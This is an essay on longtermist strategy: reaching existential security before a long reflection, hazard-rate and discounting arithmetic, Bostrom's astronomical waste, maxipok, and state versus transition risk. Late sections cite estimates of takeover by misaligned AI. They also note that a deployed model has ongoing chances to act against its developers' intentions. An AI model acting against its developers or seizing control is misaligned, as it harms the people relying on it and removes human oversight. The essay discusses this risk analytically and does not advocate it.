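# Reaching a stable, safe position first and then proceeding slowly: risk reduction against speed in humanity's long-term strategy

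## The two-stage strategy and the ideas it rests on

Some philosophers who write about humanity's long-run future favour a two-stage strategy. In the first stage, humanity concentrates on lowering the risk of irreversible disaster until its institutions and defences are mature enough to keep that risk low permanently. In the second, it takes further large steps, such as settling other star systems, only when they carry very little risk, and it takes as long as it needs to identify those steps. The strategy is mainly associated with longtermism, the moral view that the distant future matters a great deal to what people should do now. Economists who model catastrophic risk have also examined parts of it.

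The disaster in question is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. A plague that killed half the world would not count if the survivors rebuilt, but a tyranny that no later generation could remove would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three things that humanity might lose: biological survival, a working civilisation, and meaningful influence over its own future. People could survive but lose that influence, so a world where everyone is alive but nobody can ever change the regime is not safe in the sense used here. It is also conceivable that the human species could disappear while its descendants or other successors carried civilisation on.

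### From the time of perils to existential security

The strategy draws on an idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994). In *Pale Blue Dot*, he imagined that on many planets intelligent creatures discover science and gain the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought humanity had entered this period because it had become able to destroy itself, and that it might get out by using the same technology to settle other worlds, so that no single disaster could reach everyone.

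Sagan thought the alternative of giving up dangerous technology and living more simply would fail. Keeping a society at a low level of technology would require strict controls on new knowledge and an elite powerful enough to enforce them, which he expected to lead to abuse and then revolt. Even if the controls held, the society would be unable to defend itself against an asteroid. Reaching Sagan's safe position therefore requires more knowledge, as it does in later versions of the strategy.

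The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he added that if people act wisely during them, "humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill (2020), who collects these remarks in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, points out that Parfit asserted this in his books without arguing for it. Philosophers still dispute whether the danger will pass.

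William MacAskill, also a philosopher, had by then described what might come afterwards. In an interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he proposed that humanity reduce existential risk to "basically zero" and then spend perhaps 10,000 years working out what is valuable before it sets out for other stars. He called this period the long reflection. In September of the same year, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he said that humanity would need to reach "existential security" before starting the reflection, which he suggested might last a million years. He recommended this path but, when asked, thought the world very unlikely to follow it, because billions of people rarely coordinate on anything.

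The phrase "existential security" had hardly any earlier use in this sense. Toby Ord, a colleague of MacAskill's at Oxford, made it a central term in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where it means a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. (Soon afterwards Nathan Alexander Sears used the same words for something else, a framework for security policy built around human survival.) Ord's diagnosis, in a passage that the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us* reproduces, is that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that the gap exposes it to a risk that keeps rising. His remedy has three phases:

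1. reaching existential security;
2. the long reflection, in which humanity works out what to do before it makes choices it cannot undo;
3. achieving humanity's potential.

*Existential security*, an effective altruism wiki entry on the EA Forum, describes two kinds of work needed to reach security. Humanity has to preserve its potential by dealing with the most pressing risks, and protect it by making later failure almost impossible. Ord compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to changing things so that fire never again poses a serious threat. A generation could deal with its most pressing risks very well and still leave its successors no safer than it was.

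### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

"Low and stays low" needs a measure. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the second, and so on. To survive n years humanity has to get through every one of them, so its chance of doing so is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). When each hazard is small, 1 − h is very nearly e^(−h), and the product simplifies to

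S = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

The sum in the brackets is the cumulative risk, which is not a probability and can exceed 1. If the hazard changes continuously, an integral replaces the sum and the formula is exact. The chance of survival depends only on the total, so ten years at 1% reduce it as much as a hundred years at 0.1%.

Suppose the hazard today is 0.1% a year. (Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, one chance in six over the next hundred years, works out at about 0.18% a year.) The table gives the chance of survival under three assumptions about how the hazard changes. In the middle column it falls ever more slowly, to half its starting level after 50 years, a third after 100 and a quarter after 150.

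| Years from now | Hazard stays at 0.1% | Hazard falls ever more slowly | Hazard halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 86% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 77% | 93% |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 43% | 93% |

If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 1 after a thousand years, which leaves humanity a 37% chance of survival. After ten thousand years, the chance is almost zero. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 50 years, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 0.072, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 93%. Half of the total risk on that path falls in the first 50 years, and fifteen sixteenths falls in the first 200.

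A safe position therefore needs a hazard that falls fast enough. In the middle column, the hazard declines for ever, but its sum still grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero. Ord calculates that a risk held at 1% a century gives humanity another 100 centuries on average, whereas a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century leaves a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

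Under a constant hazard, humanity would be likely to survive over the long term only if that hazard were already tiny. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, puts the Earth's remaining habitable life at roughly a billion years. To keep the total risk over that span to 1%, the hazard would have to be one in 100 billion a year, which is 100 million times lower than the 0.1% in the example.

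The hazard may not fall over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models growth in a world run by transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the course of the economy, where nobody reduces existential risk. In one version, the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. When consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year, and the cumulative risk eventually grows with the square of time. In another version, the hazard levels off at a ceiling, so in the long run it is effectively constant and the probability of survival still tends to zero.

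### Three things that "speed" can mean

People who argue about whether humanity should slow down are often talking about different things.

One is the overall pace of technological progress. Ord distinguishes a one-off advancement, in which humanity reaches every later point, say, a year early, from a lasting speed-up, in which it does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 what would have taken 1,010. Delays and slow-downs are the same changes in reverse. All of these are hard to bring about. Ord thinks that advancing progress by a single year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive. He argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that whether such an advancement would be good depends heavily on whether faster progress also brings forward the end of humanity.

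Speed can also mean how fast one technology advances relative to others. MacAskill worries that synthetic biology will soon allow people to create pathogens that could kill everyone. Someone who shares this worry can want slower work on dangerous pathogens and faster work on vaccines without having a view on the general pace of invention.

Speed can also refer to deployment, the decision to use something that already exists or that people could easily build. The long reflection is slow only in this sense. MacAskill imagines a civilisation with far more technological power than today's, which could travel to other stars but for the time being does not. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gives another example of a society that could order its reliably obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He thinks this would be reckless even if the systems obeyed perfectly,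 because the society would give up the chance to reconsider.

The strategy allows rapid progress during the dangerous period, particularly in defences, and most of its slowness applies to deploying things that nobody could take back. This removes much of the apparent conflict between safety and speed. People still disagree about whether faster general progress would end the dangerous period sooner or increase the danger.

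### The three premises

The case for the strategy rests on three claims:

1. Failure costs far more than delay.
2. Humanity can reach a position in which risk is low and stays low.
3. Once humanity is there, waiting is cheap.

Comparing failure with delay starts with how long the future could be. If civilisation could last a billion years, a pause of 10,000 years would use 0.001% of that time, and even MacAskill's million years would use only 0.1%. An existential catastrophe this century would lose nearly all of that time.

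That arithmetic assumes a long future, which humanity has only if lasting safety is possible. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. If every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high therefore cannot treat 10,000 years as negligible, because they should not expect humanity to last nearly that long. MacAskill accepts that if extinction risk stays high indefinitely, the grounds for placing enormous value on reducing it disappear. Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop as the strategy requires. If he is right, neither the claim about lasting safety nor the claim about failure and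 delay holds.

The low risk of waiting depends on safety in the same way. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive the 10,000-year pause. If the hazard halved every 50 years, it would fall to about one in a million a year after five centuries, and the total risk from then on would be about 0.007%, however long humanity waited. This difference is why the order of the stages matters. It also explains why the second stage is so strict. A step that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe looks unwise when humanity could wait at a total risk of 0.007% and look for a safer way to take it.

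How much a delay matters also depends on whose lives count. An impersonal view includes people who may or may not come to exist, while a person-affecting view includes only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. The figure of 0.001% assumes the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, most of the billion years is left out of the calculation, and a fifty-year delay in some medical advance could deprive people alive today of most of what they stood to gain from it. In the January 2018 interview, MacAskill argues that nobody should be certain which view is correct, and that with trillions of possible lives at stake, even someone who finds the impersonal view rather implausible should give great weight to the long run.

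## Why a small cut in risk can outweigh a long delay

The best-known comparison of the losses from delay and from failure is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The paper opens with an argument for speed. Stars radiate energy into empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people. Potential lives are therefore lost each year that humanity has not spread to other stars, and Bostrom tries to estimate how many.

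Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ stars in total. His first estimate assumes that future people are minds running on computers. He puts the computing power obtainable from one star at 10⁴² operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁷ or less. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second. Someone who doubts that a simulated mind would be a person can use his second estimate, in which each star supports ten billion biological humans. Each second of delay then means more than 10¹³ fewer lives, which is over a thousand times Earth's present population.

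Bostrom argues that numbers like these should lead a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible to put reducing risk ahead of speed. If humanity dies out before it settles space, it loses that whole future, whereas a delay loses only a small fraction of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the decisions people make about technology might shift the date of settlement by years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that reducing this risk should be the utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He points out that people who give priority to those already alive need a different calculation.

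### Where the 10 million years comes from

The derivation is short. Suppose the future would produce value evenly over T years and then end at a fixed date. Starting D years late loses a fraction D/T of it. If V is the value of the future without any delay, and P is the chance that humanity survives to have it, the expected value is

P × V × (1 − D/T).

Now suppose that waiting D years raises the chance of survival from P to P + Δ. The wait breaks even when (P + Δ)(1 − D/T) = P, which gives

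D = T × Δ / (P + Δ).

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, D is exactly 10 million years when the extra point makes survival certain. D is 12.3 million years when the point raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. A percentage point justifies a longer delay when survival is less likely, because a delay matters only if humanity survives. This is one justification for Bostrom's word "over", and the other is that many stars will shine for far longer than a billion years.

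V drops out of the result, so the exchange rate between risk and delay doesn't depend on the figure of 10²⁹ lives a second. It depends only on how long the delay is relative to the future that it shortens. The rate would be the same if the supercluster held ten stars, or if a reader rejected simulated minds or Bostrom's guess about the computing power of a star.

The formula also implies that a one-year delay is justified if it raises the chance of survival by at least about one part in a billion. A fifty-year pause has to raise it by about five millionths of a percentage point.

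### How much of the universe a year's delay costs

The expansion of the universe gives a firmer basis for estimating the loss from delay than the convenient assumption that value flows evenly over a billion years. Because the expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything that has not yet set out. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the region humanity could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius is shrinking by about one light year a year, measured in a way that leaves out the stretching of space. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is three times 1/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. This loss amounts to about three galaxies a year.

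The table compares this loss with the simple assumption of an even flow.

| Delay | Share lost, even flow over a billion years | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 10% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 100% | about 20% |

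At the new rate, humanity would take 50 million years to lose 1% of what it could reach, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's figure. MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection would lose one part in 500,000 of what humanity could reach. These proportions hardly change for spacecraft at any speed above 2% of the speed of light, because slower craft can reach less but lose about the same share of it each year. Ord adds that a delay could be worthwhile even without reducing risk. A one-year delay would be justified if it improved what humanity went on to build in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

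These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and would need recalculating if that model is wrong. They also leave out competitors. Suppose other civilisations are spreading too, starting on average D light years apart, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. Each year of delay then loses humanity roughly 3f/D of what it could have had, where f is the speed at which civilisations spread, as a fraction of the speed of light. If they start a billion light years apart and f is close to 1, the loss is about one part in 300 million a year, so cutting risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of about 3 million years. The loss would reach one part in a million a year only if civilisations were about 3 million light years apart, not much more than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Even then, the same cut in risk would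 make up for a delay of 10,000 years.

### Discounting and a short future

The cosmology can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the practical advice. A modest discount rate reverses it.

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit t years away counts for e^(−0.01t) of its full value, and a steady flow that goes on forever is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. Starting the flow D years late multiplies its value by e^(−0.01D). Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% therefore justifies a delay of at most −ln(0.99)/0.01 years, which is almost exactly one year, compared with 10 million years without discounting.

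Under the same discount rate, a fifty-year delay reduces the value of the future by 39%. Eliminating the entire one-in-six risk that *The Precipice* gives for the next hundred years would justify waiting only 18 years. The size of the future doesn't change this, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. For a one-percentage-point cut in risk to justify a 10,000-year delay, the discount rate would have to be about one in a million a year.

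Much therefore depends on whether it is legitimate to discount future well-being. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord examines several reasons economists give for discounting. Money received later is worth less because people could have invested it in the meantime, and because later recipients will probably be richer and need it less. These are good reasons to discount money, but they don't apply to well-being itself. People may also be impatient and prefer one treat now to two later, but Ord cites experimental evidence that they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to someone else, such as a future generation. He agrees with most moral philosophers, and with economists such as Frank Ramsey and Arthur Pigou, that a person's well-being should count the same whenever that person lives. This view is persuasive because, at a discount rate of 1% a year, one death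 today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

The remaining reason for discounting is that humanity may no longer exist when the benefit is due. Ord accepts this reason but wants it modelled explicitly, as a risk that can vary over time and that people can change. A constant hazard of h a year affects the exchange rate in the same way as a discount rate of h. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year for ever, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about ten years. Anyone who shares Thorstad's view that the future may well be short should expect a figure nearer to ten years than to 10 million. But people may be able to reduce the hazard, unlike a discount rate, and the two-stage strategy is an attempt to do so. If it succeeds, the same gain in survival justifies a longer delay.

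### Adding up lives, and moving the risk

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that value adds up across people, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good, though he allows that this need only hold for some significant part of what matters. Relaxing the assumption can even strengthen his conclusion. Suppose the value of the future grows with the square root of total well-being. Extinction still loses everything, but a delay that removes 2% of the well-being removes only 1% of the value, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years instead of 10 million. On this view, the future outweighs present concerns by less, and delay matters less relative to extinction. If what matters is instead the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, extinction is bad only to the extent that later lives would have been better than earlier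 ones.

The last requirement is that people can affect the risk at all. Bostrom's conclusion holds if actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual settlement, but people disagree about how slight an effect is worth acting on. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth for the next billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. Including software minds on other worlds raises the total to 10⁵² lives, which makes even cuts too small to detect worth more than all ordinary good deeds combined.

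The philosopher Tarsney objects to this kind of reasoning in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He models how well anyone can predict effects on the far future and finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible views of how the world works, though, the case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, and many people think it unreasonable to let such probabilities decide what they do.

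Tarsney's objection is strongest when Bostrom's numbers are applied to a single donor who hopes to shift the risk by a billionth of a percentage point, because that case depends on the tiny probabilities he has in mind. A government or group of governments deciding whether to delay a dangerous technology for twenty years may be choosing between a 5% and a 4% chance of disaster, which is not a negligible difference. The two-stage strategy concerns collective choices like this, and for these the harder problem is knowing whether an action will raise or lower the risk. If a policy is 60% likely to lower the risk by one percentage point and 40% likely to raise it by the same amount, the expected cut is 0.2 points, enough to justify a delay of 2 million years at Bostrom's rate. If the odds are even, the expected cut is zero and doesn't justify any delay.

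### Whether faster progress moves the end date

The argument so far assumes that humanity's future ends on a fixed date, so a late start leaves less time. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord asks what happens if that date moves.

Ord imagines a curve showing the value of civilisation in each year, which generally rises, as it has over recent centuries. If everything, including morals and institutions, advances by one year, the whole curve shifts one year to the left. If something outside human control, such as the death of the sun, sets the end date, humanity in effect skips one year at today's level and gains one at the final level. If progress itself leads to the end, for instance through a weapon that destroys its inventors soon after they discover it, the end also comes a year earlier, so humanity skips a year at today's level and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping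 a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Write v₀ for the value of a year now and v₁ for the value of a year at the end. The gain from a one-year advance is roughly

- v₁ − v₀ if the end date is fixed;
- −v₀ if the end date moves with progress.

Suppose faster progress brings every later stage of development forward by one year, and a year of life at the end of humanity's history is ten times as good as a year today. If the date of the end is fixed, humanity gains the equivalent of nine of today's years. If humanity's own progress brings about the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses one of today's years. Let v₀ be the value of a year today, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and q the probability that the end moves with progress. The expected gain is (1 − q)v₁ − v₀, which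 is positive only if v₁/v₀ is greater than 1/(1 − q). Someone who is 90% sure that humanity will bring about its own end should therefore welcome faster progress only if the final years will be more than ten times as good as the present ones.

Neither result depends on how long humanity lasts, whereas a cut in existential risk is worth more the longer the future is. Ord uses this difference to generalize Bostrom's comparison. If humanity's end date is fixed and there is a long plateau of high value, an advance is worth more than a cut in risk only if the advance, as a fraction of humanity's lifespan, is larger than the proportional increase in the chance of survival. For a species that lasts a million years, a one-year advance is about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which he thinks would be much easier to achieve.

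Bostrom may also have overestimated the loss from delay, because humanity's end date may not be fixed. He treats it as fixed because the stars burn down on their own schedule. If humanity is going to end through its own inventions, a year's delay also postpones the end, so it loses nothing in the long run and adds a year at the present level. Ord describes himself as an advocate of progress, but he objects that the usual case for it, which rests on how much it has improved people's lives so far, does not address what will end humanity. Discounting would restore that case, since an impatient society prefers the good years early even if it gets fewer of them, but Ord finds it troubling to justify progress by disregarding the people who come last.

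As he acknowledges, his simple model also leaves out the possibility that an advance that skips a year avoids some danger too. If each year of the present period carries its own risk of nuclear war, a civilisation that gets through the period a year sooner faces that risk one fewer time. This could make the advance worthwhile even if every later danger also arrives a year early.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, had reached a similar view of progress through a different argument. He accepts that better technology has improved life and expects it to keep doing so for a while. But growth can't continue forever in a finite universe, and he expects people in the distant future to live in a world where progress has ended. It will make little difference to them whether it ended in one century or the next. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth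 century would have been far better off, and much the same events would then have followed a hundred years sooner.

Christiano thinks that changing which kinds of progress come first matters far more for the long run than speeding up progress as a whole. He reasons that nearly all the problems that could permanently alter humanity's course are of its own making, so general progress brings them closer almost as fast as it improves the means of dealing with them. Faster progress would leave civilisation better prepared for dangers whose timing doesn't depend on it, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these pose little risk of extinction in any given century compared with what people might do to themselves.

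### Maxipok and the value of what survives

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses the size of the possible future to support a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and grants that morality has other ends. Maxipok differs from the more familiar advice to pick the action with the best worst case. Extinction remains possible whatever anyone does, so the worst case is always the same, and Bostrom jokes that the familiar rule would have everyone partying as if there were no tomorrow.

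Maxipok does not recommend waiting forever. Bostrom defines technological maturity as having capabilities close to the maximum feasible, and he counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches maturity, or reaches it in a dismal form that nobody can repair. A society that made itself safe by permanently ending technological development would therefore fail by his standard, but one that paused for a million years and then continued could still succeed.

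The main objection to the rule is that surviving futures may differ enormously in value. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, separate two ways in which an action can improve the long-run future. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ changes expected value by

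(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving future better. Maxipok is based only on the first, and MacAskill and Assadi describe a case in which this leads to the wrong choice. In their example, terrorists can build weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench an authoritarian order with less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If K is 1 at the start, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the future would be worth 4% less in expectation. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were greater than 5%.

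By Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay, a permanent 5% loss of value is as bad as a 50-million-year delay if value accrues evenly over a billion years. If delay instead loses value at the rate at which galaxies become unreachable, the equivalent delay is about 250 million years.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if cases like this were rare. They would have to be rare if the future were almost certain to be either very good or close to worthless, and if nothing anyone did could move it to somewhere in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They consider three arguments for it and reject all three.

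One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. A second argument is that value has an upper limit that any decent future would approach. They reply that badness probably has no such limit, so surviving futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. A third argument is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary one, so every future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this.

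They then give two reasons to doubt Dichotomy even if one of these arguments has some force. Different groups may divide the resources of space, and that division could last indefinitely, because the great distances might let a group that holds a star system defend it against a much stronger attacker. If some groups use their share very well and others waste theirs, the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. Suppose survival is nearly certain and the groups that use their resources well are due to get half of them. Raising their share by one percentage point then adds about twice as much value as raising the chance of survival by one point, because the future that survival brings is only half as good as it could be.

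Their other reason is moral and empirical uncertainty. Someone split evenly between thinking that futures are all or nothing and thinking that they vary smoothly should put a good deal of probability on outcomes between the extremes. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick, because the all-or-nothing view could dominate the calculation if it also implies that far more is at stake. A view with stakes a thousand times higher contributes over 99% of the expected value even if it has only a 10% chance of being true. They respond that nobody knows how to compare stakes across moral theories, and that this method has no obvious stopping point, since a view with stakes another hundred times higher would dominate in turn unless it were at least a hundred times less likely.

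Defenders of maxipok have several replies. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, so a counterexample need not refute it. It is also easier to agree on, because governments with opposed values can all accept that nobody should end the world, but will not readily agree on whose values should shape the future. A defender can also adopt a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most of the ways humanity could lock itself out of the best futures would lose more than 90% of those futures' value. Those outcomes would then count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Finally, if thousands of groups divide up space, good and bad uses may average out to a total that is hard to influence.

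The last reply seems the weakest, because the average still depends on which moral views are common when the division happens, and people can influence that beforehand. The weaker form of Dichotomy is harder to dismiss. If it is right, trades like the world government, with its loss of exactly 5%, will be rare. But nobody has evidence that would settle how value is spread across possible futures, and until someone does, a rule that treats every surviving future as equally good is a poor guide.

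A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of the paper, makes a more practical complaint. The reader points out that people cannot agree whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would reduce the risk, so maxipok offers little practical guidance. But improving the future if humanity survives requires predictions that are at least as hard, so the difficulty is not a reason to prefer either approach.

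MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. Lock-in means fixing values, institutions or a distribution of power so that later generations cannot change them. Their main example is artificial general intelligence charged with enforcing a constitution. Such a system could keep exact copies of itself in many places and check them against one another, so its goals need not drift as a human institution's do. If MacAskill and Assadi are right, the arrangements that make humanity safe could last as long as the safety does. That would weaken another argument for focusing narrowly on catastrophe, which is that nothing else lasts because dictatorships fall, constitutions lapse, and their effects disappear over a million years.

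Which safe position humanity reaches may therefore matter as much as whether it reaches one. MacAskill and Assadi suggest measures that keep the choice open, such as major treaties that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. The main drawback of these measures is delay, which matters little under the exchange rate between delay and risk, as long as the danger in the meantime is small. Suppose the terrorists in their example posed a 10% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly. Setting up the world government at once would secure 95% of the value of the future, compared with 90% for never setting it up. Waiting ten years to look for an equally effective defence without the authoritarian drawbacks would carry a 1% risk of extinction. If the world government remained available as a fallback, the wait would be worthwhile as long as the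 search had more than a 19% chance of success.

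## Whether crossing the dangerous period slowly is safer than crossing it fast

A delay matters little on a cosmic scale, but it can be dangerous if humanity spends the extra time exposed to disaster. In *Tiptoe Or Dash To Future?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares two journeys. Someone walking a fixed distance in the rain who wants to keep their front as dry as possible should go as fast as they can. Someone crossing a minefield should go slowly, because the extra time to look for mines lowers the chance of stepping on one. Hanson thinks humanity is crossing a dangerous stretch of economic and technological growth, after which it will have spread through space and be very hard to destroy. If the world economy grows at 4% a year, he asks, should people prefer 2% or 8%?

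Hanson finds reasons on both sides. Humanity might use up the resources that today's technology needs before it develops the technology that replaces them, which favours speed. Political organisations also go badly wrong now and then. Faster growth may make these failures more frequent, but if doubling the growth rate less than doubles their frequency, fewer will happen before humanity is safe. On the other side, only a limited number of people think carefully about technologies before they arrive, and slower progress gives them more time for each one. Hanson guesses that going fast is better but calls it an open question.

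### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom draws the same distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. For example, each year that large nuclear arsenals exist brings another chance of nuclear war. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from making a particular change, such as creating the first AI system far more capable than any human, and ends when the change is complete. Leaving a dangerous state twice as fast halves the risk from it, but making a transition twice as fast does not necessarily halve its risk, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the chance of being blown up.

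State risk is a reason to hurry if people have a realistic prospect of reaching a period of much lower risk. Transition risk depends more on how well prepared they are when they make the transition. Bostrom thought the state risk at the time was low enough that freezing technology for a decade would be very unlikely to end in catastrophe, while ten more years of preparation might make later steps considerably safer. The same freeze would be worse if more dangerous technologies were already in use.

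Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) give a rough idea of the balance. They cover the following hundred years.

| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate | Main kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | State |
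| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Both |
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | Transition |

Engineered pandemics are hard to classify. Once many people can make deadly pathogens, the danger accrues every year, but a single experiment with a new virus is a step. Without them, the state risks in the table add up to about 0.3% over the century, compared with 10% for AI. Even if all the risk from engineered pandemics were state risk, the total would be under 4%. (Ord also gives 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other known ones, which could be of either kind.)

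Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and he made these estimates before the rapid AI progress that followed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists later estimates for AI. The medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, uses 75% for the chance of disaster if companies go at full speed from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. These are estimates of different things, but all of them are far higher than Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change.

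AI, too, is only partly a transition risk. Gan points out that training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, but that a model already in use has new chances each month to act against its developers' intentions. In Gan's main scenario, the two dangers are equally large.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares how a year's delay in building superintelligent AI would change each kind of risk. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would cut this by about one percentage point. A year's exposure to natural hazards adds only 0.0001 points. If all the other risks on Ord's list were spread evenly over the century, they would add about 0.09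 points a year, less than a tenth of the reduction from alignment research. That reduction is a guess, though. McAleese also notes that well-aligned superintelligent AI might protect humanity from other new technologies, so delaying it could leave people to face those without its help.

### Why faster progress can lower state risk

The best-known argument for speed comes from Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They begin by assuming that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Some advances, such as methods for engineering pathogens, raise the hazard, while others, such as vaccines, lower it.

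Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the hazard at that level, and p(A) the pace of progress when technology is at A, in levels per year. It is possible to add up the cumulative risk, X, over levels of technology instead of over time, because humanity passes through each level once and spends 1/p(A) years there:

X = ∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ h(A) / p(A) dA.

The risk humanity faces at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time it spends there. If humanity moves through every level twice as fast, its cumulative risk halves.

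Suppose humanity has to spend 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, then 50 at 0.3%, and then another 50 at 0.1%, after which the hazard is negligible. The cumulative risk is 0.25, which gives a 78% chance of survival. At twice the pace, each stage lasts 25 years, the cumulative risk is 0.125, and the chance of survival is 88%. The faster crossing is safer overall, but it is more dangerous between years 25 and 50, because the hazard triples after 25 years instead of 50. People living through those years might well think that speed had made the world more dangerous.

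If progress stops, the hazard stays constant, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs and heavily polluting industrialisation. If they did so often enough, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

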